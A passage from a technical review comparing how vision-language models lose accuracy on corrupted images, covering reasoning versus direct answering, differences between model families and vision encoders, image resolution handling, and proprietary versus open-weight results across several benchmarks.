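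On MMBench, where direct and thinking versions score within a point of each other before corruption, the gap in their losses nearly disappears. The smaller thinking version loses 1.8 points on average and its direct counterpart loses 1.9. The larger thinking version loses 3.0 points and its direct counterpart 2.5.

The prompt probably accounts for much of the thinking model's 14.8-point lead on clean MMMU-Pro images. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), thinking versions beat ordinary ones on MMMU-Pro by only 2.6 points at 30 billion parameters (63.0 against 60.4) and 2.8 points at 32 billion (68.1 against 65.3). Those models are larger than the two in the worked example, but VLM-RobustBench also tested an ordinary 30-billion-parameter version and got just 40.7% with its letter-only prompt. The two models in the worked example therefore differ in whether they may reason before answering,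 as well as in training.

Asking the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model to reason step by step raises its average drop from 0.5 to 3.1 points, close to the thinking version's 3.8. That model's larger loss seems to come mainly from reasoning, with its special training adding little.

### Charts and documents in OCR-Robust

Cheng and colleagues also compared direct answers, step-by-step prompting and thinking versions on questions that combine reading with reasoning. The table covers their charts, tables and geometry diagrams. The last column is clean accuracy multiplied by worst-case retention.

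| Model and mode | Clean accuracy | Worst-case retention | Accuracy in the worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, direct | 49.4% | 0.632 | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, step by step | 76.1% | 0.594 | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking version | 78.2% | 0.624 | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, direct | 49.7% | 0.555 | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, step by step | 70.9% | 0.624 | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, thinking version | 77.0% | 0.579 | 44.6% |

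The Qwen thinking models have the highest clean accuracy of all 18 systems on this material, but lose about 40% of that accuracy in the worst condition. Cheng and colleagues conclude that thinking improves accuracy but not robustness, and contrast the larger Qwen model's 0.624 with Gemini 3 Flash's 0.860. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because the two developers' models also differ in other ways. The Qwen thinking models keep about the same share of their accuracy as their direct versions do, and their accuracy in the worst condition is 17 percentage points higher.

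On documents, the thinking versions also keep a larger share of their performance, possibly because documents allow cross-checking. Worst-case retention is 0.875 for the larger thinking model and 0.770 for its direct counterpart. For the smaller pair, it is 0.859 with thinking and 0.788 without. A reasoning model can check whether the items on a receipt add up to the total it read, and re-examine a doubtful digit if they don't. Cheng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

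Turning off thinking mode in Gemini 3 Flash lowers its worst-case retention by only about 0.01 on both documents and charts, and slightly raises its clean accuracy.

Step-by-step prompting raised clean accuracy for all three models that Cheng and colleagues tested, by 17 to 30 points on documents and 5 to 27 on charts. They conclude that it does not reliably prevent worst-case failures, but its effect on worst-case retention remains uncertain. Retention rose in five of their six comparisons, though some changes are small. The one decline, from 0.632 to 0.594 for Qwen3-VL-8B on charts, is well within the 95% interval for the direct-prompting result (0.560 to 0.708).

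The thinking versions keep their lead on OCR-Robust but not under the strongest upsampling on MMMU-Pro, probably because the OCR-Robust images remain partly readable. Reasoning cannot help once a corruption removes nearly all the information a question depends on.

### Misread input or more to lose?

The larger losses of models that reason have two plausible explanations. Reasoning may build on misread input and turn a small perceptual error into a wrong answer. Alternatively, a model that gets more out of a clean image may have more to lose when the image is damaged.

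Several studies support the first explanation indirectly. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) found a correlation of more than 0.96 between the rate of hallucination (mentioning things not in the picture) during thinking and the rate in the final answer. The model directed less than 4% of its attention to the image while writing the answer. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found that reasoning models attend less to the image than the models they derive from, and that reasoning without hallucinations almost always led to answers without them. According to *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025), attention to the image falls further as the reasoning gets longer.

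These findings show how an error could spread, but they don't measure how often corruption causes such an error. Attention is also a weak measure of reliance on the image, because a long chain of text takes up attention even if the model has already extracted what it needs from the image.

Rehman and Shafique classified the errors that appeared as they cropped images from one side, and found that failures of symbolic reasoning dominated for most models. They infer that missing image content disrupts reasoning more than perception. But their categories rely on cues such as numerical or logical mistakes, so a model that solves the wrong equation because it can't see one term could count as a reasoning failure even though the error began in perception.

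The second explanation fits the results under the strongest upsampling well. The direct 8-billion-parameter model loses 78% of its visual gain, and the thinking version would lose 88% if it also scored 23.8% without an image. On that assumption, both models lose most of the benefit of the image.

It fits the average loss poorly. The direct version loses 4.7% of its visual gain on average. At that rate, the thinking version would need a visual gain of about 81 points to lose 3.8 points, which is impossible for a model that scores 50%. However, if the sample had 324 questions, the direct version's average loss amounts to fewer than two of them, so an unlucky clean run could have distorted this calculation.

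The objection is somewhat firmer on MMBench, where step-by-step prompting slightly lowered the clean accuracy of both Qwen models, from 88.4% to 86.9% and from 90.2% to 89.6%. Yet their average drops on corrupted images rose from 1.9 to 2.5 points and from 2.5 to 3.2. A higher starting score cannot explain these increases, though they amount to only five or six questions out of 869.

Saxena and colleagues do not report the thinking versions' score without an image, which is the most useful missing measurement. Asadi and colleagues found that thinking mode raised accuracy both with and without images, so the missing score may be above 23.8%. If it is above 26.9%, the larger thinking version did worse with the strongly upsampled image than it would have done with none, which would suggest that the damaged image misled it. A lower score would leave both explanations open.

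A tester could also compare the direct and thinking versions only on questions that both answer correctly in several runs with clean images. If the thinking version still got more of these wrong when the images were corrupted, a higher initial score could not be the reason. Repeated runs matter because VLM-RobustBench used random sampling for the thinking versions but deterministic output for the others. The tester should also count answers cut off by the length limit, which was 8,192 tokens (pieces of text) for the thinking versions. A blurred image could make a model reason for longer and reach the limit before answering, even if it read the image correctly.

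A tester could separate reading errors from reasoning errors by giving the model the correct text. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) presents the same question as text, as an image or as both, and also asks models to transcribe the image before solving the problem. Using this design with corrupted images would show how much accuracy recovers when the model has the correct text. The test would also need clean images as a control, because answers vary with the format even when the model reads perfectly. InternVL3-14B made no transcription errors on one question set and scored about 73% with either text or images, but it solved 88.7% of the questions in at least one format.

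Finally, a test could insert an error directly into the model's reasoning. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) starts a model's reasoning with a misleading passage and lets the model continue. To test the effect of corruption, the inserted text could contain a single misreading from a blurred image, such as 18.50 for 13.50, while the model sees the clean image. If the model usually kept the wrong figure, its reasoning would be passing on errors that it could correct by checking the image again.

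## How do open-weight model families differ, and why?

The four model families in VLM-RobustBench do worst on the same few corruptions. They differ most under noise and pixelation, where InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 lose about twice as many points as Qwen3-VL. The evidence suggests that the vision encoder is the main cause, but the only experiment that changed the encoder and kept the rest of the training the same tested deliberate attacks rather than accidental damage.

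### Losses at the strongest settings

The table gives the drop on MMBench, in percentage points, that Saxena and colleagues report for each family. The results cover one Gemma 3 model, two Molmo2 models, and three models from each of the other families.

| Corruption, strongest setting | Qwen3-VL | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 28.7 | 33.5 | 32.1 | 30.6 |
| Elastic warping | 25.3 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 26.3 |
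| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 9.7 | 13.2 | 13.4 |
| Solarising | 9.0 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.9 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 5.6 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Downsampling | 4.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Glass blur | 4.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.3 | – | – | 0.6 |

Solarising turns every pixel above a chosen brightness into its negative. Shot noise is a form of random grain.

Upsampling lowers individual models' accuracy by 26 to 34 points, and elastic warping lowers it by 23 to 29. JPEG compression has almost no effect. Its accuracy drop is unpublished for Gemma 3 and Molmo2, but it can be at most 4.3 points for Gemma 3 and about 1 point for Molmo2, because only those percentages of their answers changed from right to wrong.

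Darkening an image to a tenth of its brightness also does fairly little harm. It lowers scores by an average of 1.6 points across the nine models, compared with 8.1 for the mildest glass blur. However, the published figures for darkening conflict. The Qwen3-VL models reportedly lose 4.0 points on average, but only about 3.1% of their answers change from right to wrong, which is too few to account for that loss.

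### Are the models "spatially fragile"?

Saxena and colleagues conclude that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". In support, they report that nine spatial or resampling operations cause 65.5% (38 of 58) of the drops of more than ten points on MMBench.

The results for individual models and families show that upsampling at the middle and high settings and warping at the high setting account for 27 of the 38, three for each of the nine models. Zoom blur adds six and pixelation four. Rotation, shearing, affine change, perspective change and downsampling together account for the remaining one. A model that tolerates a picture tilted by 30 degrees is not fragile to spatial change in general.

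Operations outside those nine cause the remaining 20 large drops. Flips and colour inversion cause nine of these drops, solarising five, shot noise four and mild glass blur two. Solarising, inversion and shot noise leave every pixel in its place, so large drops can occur even when the image content does not move.

An experiment on object recognition also counts against the broad claim. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) cut pictures of objects into pieces and shuffled them, which destroys shape but keeps texture. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, two early open-weight models, lost only 1.6 and 2.3 points in their text answers. When the pictures contained only edges, which keep shape but remove texture and colour, both models lost about 15 points. A third model, InstructBLIP, lost 7.0 points on the shuffled pictures and 9.9 on the edge pictures.

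Naming an object doesn't require knowing where its parts are, so shuffling might well lower accuracy more on questions about position. The result is also compatible with the hypothesis that warping harms models by rearranging pixels inside the encoder's patches, since shuffling larger pieces leaves most of the content within each patch intact. Testing this hypothesis would require comparing displacements smaller than a patch with displacements of whole patches, at the same overall strength.

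Saxena and colleagues also do not report whether people could still answer the questions from the most strongly warped pictures. In both the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families, the average loss from warping rises from under one point at the low setting to about 25 at the high one, and some of that loss may be unavoidable.

### What upsampling might do to the picture

The largest losses come from upsampling, which enlarges the image by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 6 and interpolates the new pixels from their neighbours. The preprint doesn't describe what happens to the enlarged image next, so this result can be read in two ways that lead to opposite conclusions.

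On the first reading, the program enlarges the whole picture and passes it on, which removes no information. A model that shrinks large pictures before processing them would end up with nearly the original, so a loss of 30 points would suggest a serious defect in how models handle size.

If the program enlarges the picture and then crops it back to its original dimensions, the model would see 44% of the original area at the lowest setting, 11% at the middle one and about 3% at the highest. Most of the loss would then come from missing content, which no model could recover.

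The size of the losses fits cropping better. The strongest upsampling removes 65.6% of what the models gain from having an image, while the strongest downsampling, which destroys nearly all fine detail, removes about 16%. Adding redundant pixels is unlikely to do four times as much harm as discarding real ones.

Enlargement can also help. In the Res-Bench experiments, Li and colleagues enlarged small pictures with DiffIR, a program that generates plausible missing detail. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose by 2.8 points when they enlarged pictures from 224 to 448 pixels, and by 2.6 points from 448 to 896. Although DiffIR does more than interpolate, the results show that a larger picture need not confuse a model.

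The released code or one example image with known dimensions would settle the question. Until then, the upsampling results are weak evidence about any property of the models, including how much a thinking model's performance drops on poor input.

### Why glass blur does less harm at higher settings

Glass blur displaces nearby pixels and normally also smooths the picture. In VLM-RobustBench, the loss from glass blur shrinks as the setting rises. At the three levels, from lowest to highest, Qwen3-VL loses 7.0, 5.6 and 4.1 points, and InternVL3.5 loses 9.8, 8.3 and 7.1.

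Saxena and colleagues list only one parameter for glass blur, the width of the smoothing, which rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 1.3. If pixels move the same distance at every setting, a higher setting only smooths the same scrambled picture more, which may hide the jagged false edges that scrambling creates. The "low" setting would then scramble the image as much as the others but smooth those edges the least.

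This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the direction of the trend and its presence in both families with full results. It also makes the comparison with darkening less surprising. The glass blur that causes the eight-point drop is labeled mild and may look mild, but it disturbs fine detail throughout the image.

### Does a flipped picture keep its correct answer?

Turning a picture upside down lowers MMBench scores by 10.3 points, and mirroring it left to right lowers them by 6.9. Part of both drops is probably due to the answer key, which wasn't updated to match the altered pictures. The changes also reverse any writing in the picture, which makes it hard for people to read too.

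The mirrored pictures provide a rough control for the upside-down ones. A mirrored dog or street looks as natural as the original, so much of the 6.9-point loss on mirrored pictures probably comes from questions about direction and from reversed text. Upside-down pictures have similar problems, with above and below exchanged, but they also show objects in an unusual position. The 3.4-point difference between the two losses is therefore a better first estimate of the effect of unusual orientation than the full 10.3-point loss on upside-down pictures. The estimate is rough because MMBench may not contain equal numbers of questions about left and right and about above and below.

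Colour inversion, which lowers scores by 10.1 points, can also make the answer key wrong when a question concerns colour. Swapping the colour channels changes the colours but keeps every shape, and it lowers scores by 3.2 points, the same as removing colour. Wrong answer keys and missing colour might therefore explain about a third of the loss from inversion. The share could be higher because inversion also swaps light and dark.

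These problems affect comparisons between families too. Saxena and colleagues call InternVL3.5 sensitive to flips, and its smallest model went from right to wrong on 15.7% of all questions when the pictures were upside down. But if the answer key isn't updated for the flipped pictures, a model that describes them accurately loses more points than one that answers from habit. To tell real errors from accurate descriptions, a tester would need to correct the key for direction and colour questions and set aside questions that require reading.

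### Where the families differ

The families degrade by similar amounts on average. Across all 133 settings, the mean drop on MMBench, calculated from the published corruption errors and visual gains, is about 2.0 points for Qwen3-VL, 2.3 for Molmo2, 2.8 for Gemma 3 and 3.1 for InternVL3.5.

The gap is wider for severe losses. Every model loses more than ten points under each of the three upsampling and warping settings described above. The two Molmo2 models have no other losses that large. The three Qwen3-VL models have five others between them, the single Gemma model has six, and the three InternVL3.5 models have 20 between them.

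Shot noise and pixelation account for much of this. The seven-point gap between InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL on each corruption is about 60 of the 869 questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap under shot noise remains when losses are measured as a share of visual gain. Gemma 3 loses 29% of its gain, InternVL3.5 27%, Molmo2 12% and Qwen3-VL 11%.

Gemma's position is the least certain, because we can't tell what is typical of the family from one 12-billion-parameter model. On MMMU-Pro it looks fragile almost everywhere, losing more than one point in 71% of the mildest settings. But its average drop there is only about 2.6 points, so much of the pattern could be due to the model getting a few extra questions right by luck on the uncorrupted images.

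Molmo2 at 4 and 8 billion parameters withstands shot noise better than Gemma 3 at 12 billion, so parameter count does not explain the differences between families. The families also differ in training data, vision encoder, connector and image resizing. Comparing their scores cannot show which of these matters, so studies that measure the stages inside a model or replace one part of it give better evidence.

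### Vision encoder or connector?

Chandhok and colleagues measured the loss at successive stages of four early models. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an object's name from a model's internal vectors. One probe used the output of the vision encoder and another used the output of the connector. They tested on clean photographs from the Pascal VOC object dataset and on versions corrupted with four kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, and snow. They also measured the models' ordinary text answers.

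The table shows the average loss of accuracy under corruption, in points.

| Model | After the vision encoder | After the connector | Text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | −0.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7.6 | 8.4 | 6.8 |

Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the connector is a weak point in the LLaVA models. They consider its simple network less stable than the BLIP models' more elaborate connector, which uses attention to select visual information.

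In their results, nearly all of the difference between the two families is already present after the vision encoder, where the LLaVA models lose more than twice as much as the BLIP models. The connector adds 0.5 and 0.8 points to the loss in the LLaVA models, and 0.8 and 0.0 in the BLIP models, so a steadier connector is not needed to explain why the BLIP models lose less.

The text answers lose the least accuracy when images are corrupted. Chandhok and colleagues suggest that much of the visual information never reaches the answer, so corrupting it cannot affect the answer. On clean images, BLIP-2 answers only 38% of the questions correctly, although the probe on its encoder reaches 98%. The small loss therefore doesn't show that the language model repairs the damage.

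The probes average the vectors over the whole picture, which discards most information about position, and they test only object names. The study did not test warping or pixelation. Its results can show where in these four models noise and blur harm recognition, but not where warping causes harm or whether the same holds for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5.

### Swapping the encoder

A cleaner test is to train the same multimodal model several times with different vision encoders. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) did this with LLaVA-1.5 in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, keeping the language model and the two training stages the same. They tested the resulting models against deliberate attacks on the image.

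Two of the encoders have the same architecture and size but different training. One is the standard CLIP encoder, and the other was trained to match adversarially perturbed images with text. The table shows average accuracy on four question sets.

| Encoder | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 54.5% | 12.5% |
| Trained on attacked pictures and text | 51.9% | 32.5% |

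Changing how the encoder was trained raised accuracy under attack by 20 points and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by less than three. When Malik and colleagues kept the standard encoder and instead trained the connector and language model on attacked pictures, accuracy under their strongest attack stayed at zero and clean accuracy fell to 36.5%. With the resistant encoder, the same training raised accuracy under that attack from 25.9% to 30.2%.

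Encoder training also affected accuracy on clean images. With one resistant encoder, LLaVA correctly answered 42.3% of questions about text in photographs. After that encoder was trained further on ImageNet, where the task is to name objects, LLaVA correctly answered 21.0%. Two model families could differ in a similar way on charts or signs because their encoders were trained on different data.

This is the best isolated of the candidate causes, but it concerns a different kind of damage. The attacks in the table change each colour value by at most 3% of its range, in a pattern tailored to the model. Warping shifts whole edges and changes many pixels far more, and shot noise is strong but random. An encoder that resists the attacks may therefore not resist warping or shot noise. Malik and colleagues found that moderate random noise barely affected the standard model's answers on clean pictures,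 although attacks defeated it completely.

The evidence for accidental corruption is only indirect. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) cites a comparison of 84 CLIP models by Tu and colleagues, which found that encoder architecture strongly affects sensitivity to blur. Running the LLaVA versions trained by Malik and colleagues on images with ordinary noise, blur and warping would be a direct test and need no new training.

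### Native or fixed resolution

Models also differ in how they handle image size. Some process each image at its original size, called native resolution, so a small image produces few patches. Others cut a large image into tiles and add a thumbnail of the whole. Older designs resize every image to one fixed size.

Li and colleagues compared these designs in Res-Bench. They selected 1,200 questions about sharp pictures more than 1,344 pixels wide and high, and shrank each picture to 12 sizes, from 1,344 to 112 pixels on the longer side. The table covers the six open-weight models, and its last column is accuracy at the smallest size divided by accuracy at the largest.

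| Model | Design | 112 pixels | 448 pixels | 1,344 pixels | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Native | 36.2% | 53.2% | 59.9% | 60% |
| Kimi-VL | Native | 36.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 64% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Tiles | 36.3% | 50.3% | 58.5% | 62% |
| InternVL-2.5 | Tiles | 40.3% | 53.3% | 55.6% | 72% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Tiles | 42.0% | 51.5% | 53.8% | 78% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | Fixed | 33.3% | 38.0% | 40.4% | 82% |

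The paper concludes that native-resolution models have higher peak performance but are less robust than models that split images into tiles. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision fit this pattern, but MiniCPM-o-2.6 uses tiles and loses as much as the native-resolution models. This exception weakens the conclusion considerably because the comparison has only two models in one group and three in the other.

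Part of the conclusion also comes from the measure. To score instability, they add up the changes in accuracy from each size to the next, ignoring whether accuracy rises or falls:

total fluctuation = sum of |accuracy at the next size − accuracy at this size|

MiniCPM-o-2.6 improves or holds steady with each increase in image size, so its fluctuation of 22.2 points equals its total improvement from the smallest size to the largest. For Qwen2.5-VL, 23.7 of the 29.9 points are net improvement. A model that makes better use of large images therefore counts as less stable. Li and colleagues recognise this problem for mPLUG-Owl3, attributing its low fluctuation to its narrow range of scores, but the problem also affects the other models.

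The loss of accuracy on small pictures could come from missing detail or from the smaller number of patches. Padding the pictures with blank borders tests the second explanation, because it adds patches without adding information. Padding changed Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on 224-pixel pictures by at most about one point in either direction. On 448-pixel pictures, it raised accuracy by up to 2.1 points but lowered it slightly at the largest padded size. The number of patches therefore has some effect, but more patches alone do not make up for lost detail.

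Unlike enlarging the image, padding does not spread the object over more patches. The experiment did not include plain enlargement by interpolation, which would have tested both this effect and the puzzling upsampling result in VLM-RobustBench.

The type of question mattered more than the model design. Li and colleagues fitted straight lines to the results from all models. In these fits, increasing image size from 112 to 1,344 pixels raises accuracy by about two points for coarse perception and 46 points for reading text. The actual accuracy for reading text rises steeply up to a certain image size and then levels off.

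Resolution handling does not explain the family differences in VLM-RobustBench and even predicts the wrong order. Shrinking images hurts Qwen2.5-VL more than InternVL-2.5 in Res-Bench, but the strongest downsampling in VLM-RobustBench hurts InternVL3.5 about twice as much as Qwen3-VL. However, the benchmarks test different model generations and may shrink images differently. If VLM-RobustBench restores images to their original dimensions after shrinking them, the number of patches stays the same and only detail is lost.

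Erol expected native resolution to reduce the effect of blur, and compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which uses it, with SmolVLM2-500M, a small fixed-resolution model. With blur, each model missed three of 100 questions that it had previously answered correctly. These errors are too few to reveal a moderate difference, and Erol notes that the models also differ in size and numerical precision.

Training on images of mixed sizes may help. After Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5-VL model on spatial reasoning questions with such images, its overall accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.8%, but its total fluctuation hardly changed, going from 22.4 to 22.0 points. They do not report a version trained on the same questions with only full-size images, so the gain may come from the questions rather than the mixture of sizes.

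### The shrinking spread of embeddings

CLIP encodes each picture as one vector, its embedding, and pictures with similar content should have embeddings close together. *Mint* (2025) measured how widely these embeddings spread out under 15 corruptions at five severity levels. For every corruption, the embeddings moved closer together as severity rose, both within each class of object and between classes, so pictures of different things became harder to tell apart. The spread between classes correlated very strongly with accuracy.

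*Uniformity First* (2025) uses a related measure, how evenly embeddings cover the available space, to indicate how much image information they retain.

The shrinkage describes the damage more precisely than accuracy does, but it does not establish a cause. *Mint* presents it as a possible cause of the decline, but any corruption that removes information would probably lower both spread and accuracy. Shrinkage alone also may not affect a multimodal model. If all distances shrank by the same factor, a connector could in principle learn to scale them back up, and the language model would lose no information.

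The probe results suggest that much of the information survives corruption. From the output of LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder, a simple classifier could still name the object in 90.8% of the corrupted Pascal VOC pictures. It is unknown whether the embeddings of InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 shrink more under shot noise than those of Qwen3-VL and Molmo2. If they don't, shrinkage can't explain why the families' losses differ.

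## Are proprietary models more robust than open-weight ones?

Published comparisons don't show that proprietary models as a group withstand corruption better than open-weight ones. In OCR-Robust, Google's Gemini 3 Flash keeps more of its accuracy than any of the 12 open-weight models, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 keeps less on average than most of them. GPT-4o comes first in one older benchmark and loses the most in another.

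Proprietary models could differ in robustness from open-weight ones if their developers trained on more data or more varied images, but outsiders mostly can't check this. Keeping the parameters private does not itself make a vision encoder more resistant to blur. A claim about proprietary models as a group therefore needs results from several developers on each side, but most comparisons include only one or two proprietary developers.

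### OCR-Robust's leader is a single model

Cheng and colleagues conclude that closed-source models lead in overall robustness on questions that combine reading with reasoning. The table shows average and worst-case retention. "Charts" again includes tables and geometry diagrams. The last two rows are taken or calculated from the 12 open-weight results.

| System | Documents, average | Documents, worst case | Charts, average | Charts, worst case |
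|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 0.998 | 0.932 | 0.977 | 0.870 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.986 | 0.920 | 0.980 | 0.860 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.986 | 0.882 | 0.931 | 0.762 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.911 | 0.799 | 0.876 | 0.717 |
| Best open-weight result | 0.961 | 0.875 | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Open-weight average | 0.934 | 0.818 | 0.899 | 0.638 |

The main evidence cited for the robustness of "closed-source models" is average retention of at least 0.986 and worst-case retention of at least 0.920 on documents. Only Gemini 3 Flash meets both thresholds, with and without thinking, so this evidence comes from one model in two modes. GPT-5.1 also does well, but GPT-5.2 has lower average retention than 11 of the 12 open-weight models on documents and 10 of the 12 on charts.

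The exact rank of GPT-5.2 is uncertain. Its 95% interval for average retention on documents (0.880 to 0.943) overlaps the intervals of all six open-weight models that have one. But it lies entirely below the intervals for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which start at 0.948 and 0.965. The evidence that GPT-5.2 differs from these two proprietary models is therefore stronger than the evidence that it differs from the open-weight ones.

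The worst-case results on charts best support a general proprietary advantage, because all four proprietary entries beat at least 11 of the 12 open-weight models there. Gemini 3 Flash's interval (0.793 to 0.914) is just above Llama-4-Scout's (0.616 to 0.790) and well above those of the other five open-weight models with published intervals. InternVL3.5-14B, the best open-weight model on this measure, has no published interval.

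Nine of the 12 open-weight models belong to the Qwen3-VL or InternVL3.5 families, so a weakness shared within one family counts several times in the open-weight average. The proprietary models come only from OpenAI and Google, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to their budget.

### How the composite index lifts GPT-5.2

The argument that closed-source models are more robust relies partly on the Corruption Robustness Index, which combines clean accuracy with average and worst-case retention. The table shows how many of the 12 open-weight models GPT-5.2 beats on each measure. The fourth row uses the product of average and worst-case retention, without clean accuracy.

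| Measure | Documents | Charts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 10 | 10 |
| Average retention | 1 | 2 |
| Worst-case retention | 6 | 11 |
| Average × worst-case retention | 3 | 11 |
| Corruption Robustness Index | 8 | 12 |

On documents, GPT-5.2 ranks ahead of three open-weight models by worst-case retention alone, and ahead of eight when the index also includes clean accuracy. On charts, including clean accuracy moves it up only one place, because its worst-case retention is already higher than that of every open-weight model except InternVL3.5-14B. Its high index on charts therefore reflects robustness to corruption as well as accuracy on clean images.

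Clean accuracy has the opposite effect for GPT-5.1. The model beats every open-weight model on both kinds of retention for documents, but its clean accuracy is only 60.6%, which puts its index below those of four open-weight models.

GPT-5.2 still answers more document questions correctly than GPT-5.1 when the images are corrupted. Multiplying clean accuracy by average retention gives roughly 68% for GPT-5.2 and 60% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2's lead shrinks from 14 points on clean images to about eight on corrupted ones.

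A side experiment tested GPT-5.4 on the document questions. Its average retention is 0.917, close to GPT-5.2's, and its index is 0.840. Its accuracy in the worst condition, calculated from these two figures, is about 65%, compared with 60% for GPT-5.2. Cheng and colleagues also added one, two or three worked examples to GPT-5.4's prompt, and its retention was 0.941, 0.916 and 0.930, respectively. Changing the prompt moved retention by about as much as the gap between GPT-5.2 and the average open-weight model.

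The benchmark may also favour some proprietary models, because GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 312 of its 482 document questions. A model may more easily answer questions that it or a closely related model wrote. This would raise its clean accuracy, and therefore its index, without making it more resistant to corruption.

### GPT-4o ranks first in R-Bench but loses most in MLLM-IC

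The supplement to *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* gives clean and corrupted accuracy for 11 models on the mini set of MLLM-IC. These are 2025 results, and newer models have since replaced all the leading ones. The table shows the two proprietary models and four of the nine open-weight ones.

| Model | Type | Clean | Corrupted | Drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
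| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 70.5% | 62.2% | 8.3 points | 88% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Open-weight | 65.9% | 58.9% | 7.0 points | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Open-weight | 78.7% | 71.9% | 6.8 points | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Proprietary | 79.7% | 73.2% | 6.5 points | 92% |
| DeepSeek-VL | Open-weight | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points | 92% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Open-weight | 66.6% | 62.7% | 3.9 points | 94% |

GPT-4o's accuracy drops more than any other model's, both in points and as a share of its clean accuracy. The drops for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B differ by 0.3 points, or about five of the 1,700 questions, so the best proprietary and best open-weight models are practically equally robust.

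The order also changes with the type of corruption. Blur lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 16.9 points, Gemini's by 14.4 and Qwen's by 13.4. Noise reversed the order, lowering GPT-4o's accuracy by only 6.6 points, Gemini's by 8.6 and Qwen's by 11.8. A benchmark with more kinds of noise and fewer kinds of blur could therefore make GPT-4o look robust.

R-Bench gave a very different picture a year earlier. In that benchmark, Li and colleagues tested four proprietary and 16 open-weight models in 2024 and ranked them on two measures. Absolute robustness is the score on corrupted images alone. Relative robustness also takes the clean image into account:

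relative robustness = score on the clean image × agreement between the clean and corrupted answers

Proprietary models took the top three places on absolute robustness, with GPT-4o at 0.635, GPT-4 Turbo at 0.572 and Gemini Pro at 0.571. The best open-weight model, InternLM-XComposer2, scored 0.564. But Li and colleagues conclude that open-weight models showed better relative robustness.

The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. GPT-4o also came first on relative robustness, and the four proprietary models averaged 0.436, compared with 0.385 for the 16 open-weight ones. But open-weight models took second, third and fifth place, so the best of them came closer to the proprietary models on this measure.

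Captions account for some of that. The two Gemini models ranked second and fourth for relative robustness on multiple-choice questions but 18th and 19th on captions. A model that words its captions differently each time may get a low agreement score even if it detects the same things in both images. Relative robustness also multiplies by the clean score, whereas retention divides by it, so a generally accurate model has an advantage here too.

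The choice of measure can't explain why GPT-4o does so well in R-Bench and so badly in MLLM-IC. If we rank the MLLM-IC models only by accuracy on corrupted images, as R-Bench's absolute measure does, GPT-4o is still eighth of 11, just behind LLaVA-1.5, which R-Bench placed 17th of 20.

On uncorrupted images in MLLM-IC, GPT-4o scores 70.5%, barely higher than the 70.1% of HoneyBee, an early open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. The questions may not have suited GPT-4o, or it may have refused some of them or answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. The MLLM-IC supplement gives no refusal rates, so these possibilities remain open.

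Other results for GPT-4o are just as mixed. In WildDoc, its score fell by twice as many points as the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-72B's when the lighting changed. But on the most heavily corrupted charts in CHAOS, it kept a larger share of its accuracy on clean charts than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did.

### Newer comparisons

Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, tested 14 systems that accept text, images or video, and sound. Six are proprietary, all versions of Gemini, and the other eight are "open or open-API". The 273 questions came with all three kinds of input, and the researchers corrupted one or more of these inputs without changing the question or answer.

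Strong visual noise lowered the accuracy of the six Gemini models by 8.9 to 15.6 points, with an average of 11.6. In the other group, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus lost 3.3 points and Baichuan-Omni-1.5 lost 15.7. The 12.4-point difference between these two is larger than the 6.7-point range among the Gemini models. Kang and colleagues describe the main patterns as largely the same in both groups.

| System | Clean | Strong visual noise | Drop |
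|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2% | 73.6% | 10.6 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.4% | 62.8% | 15.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 63.6% | 11.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.6% | 70.4% | 3.3 points |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 74.5% | 65.4% | 9.1 points |

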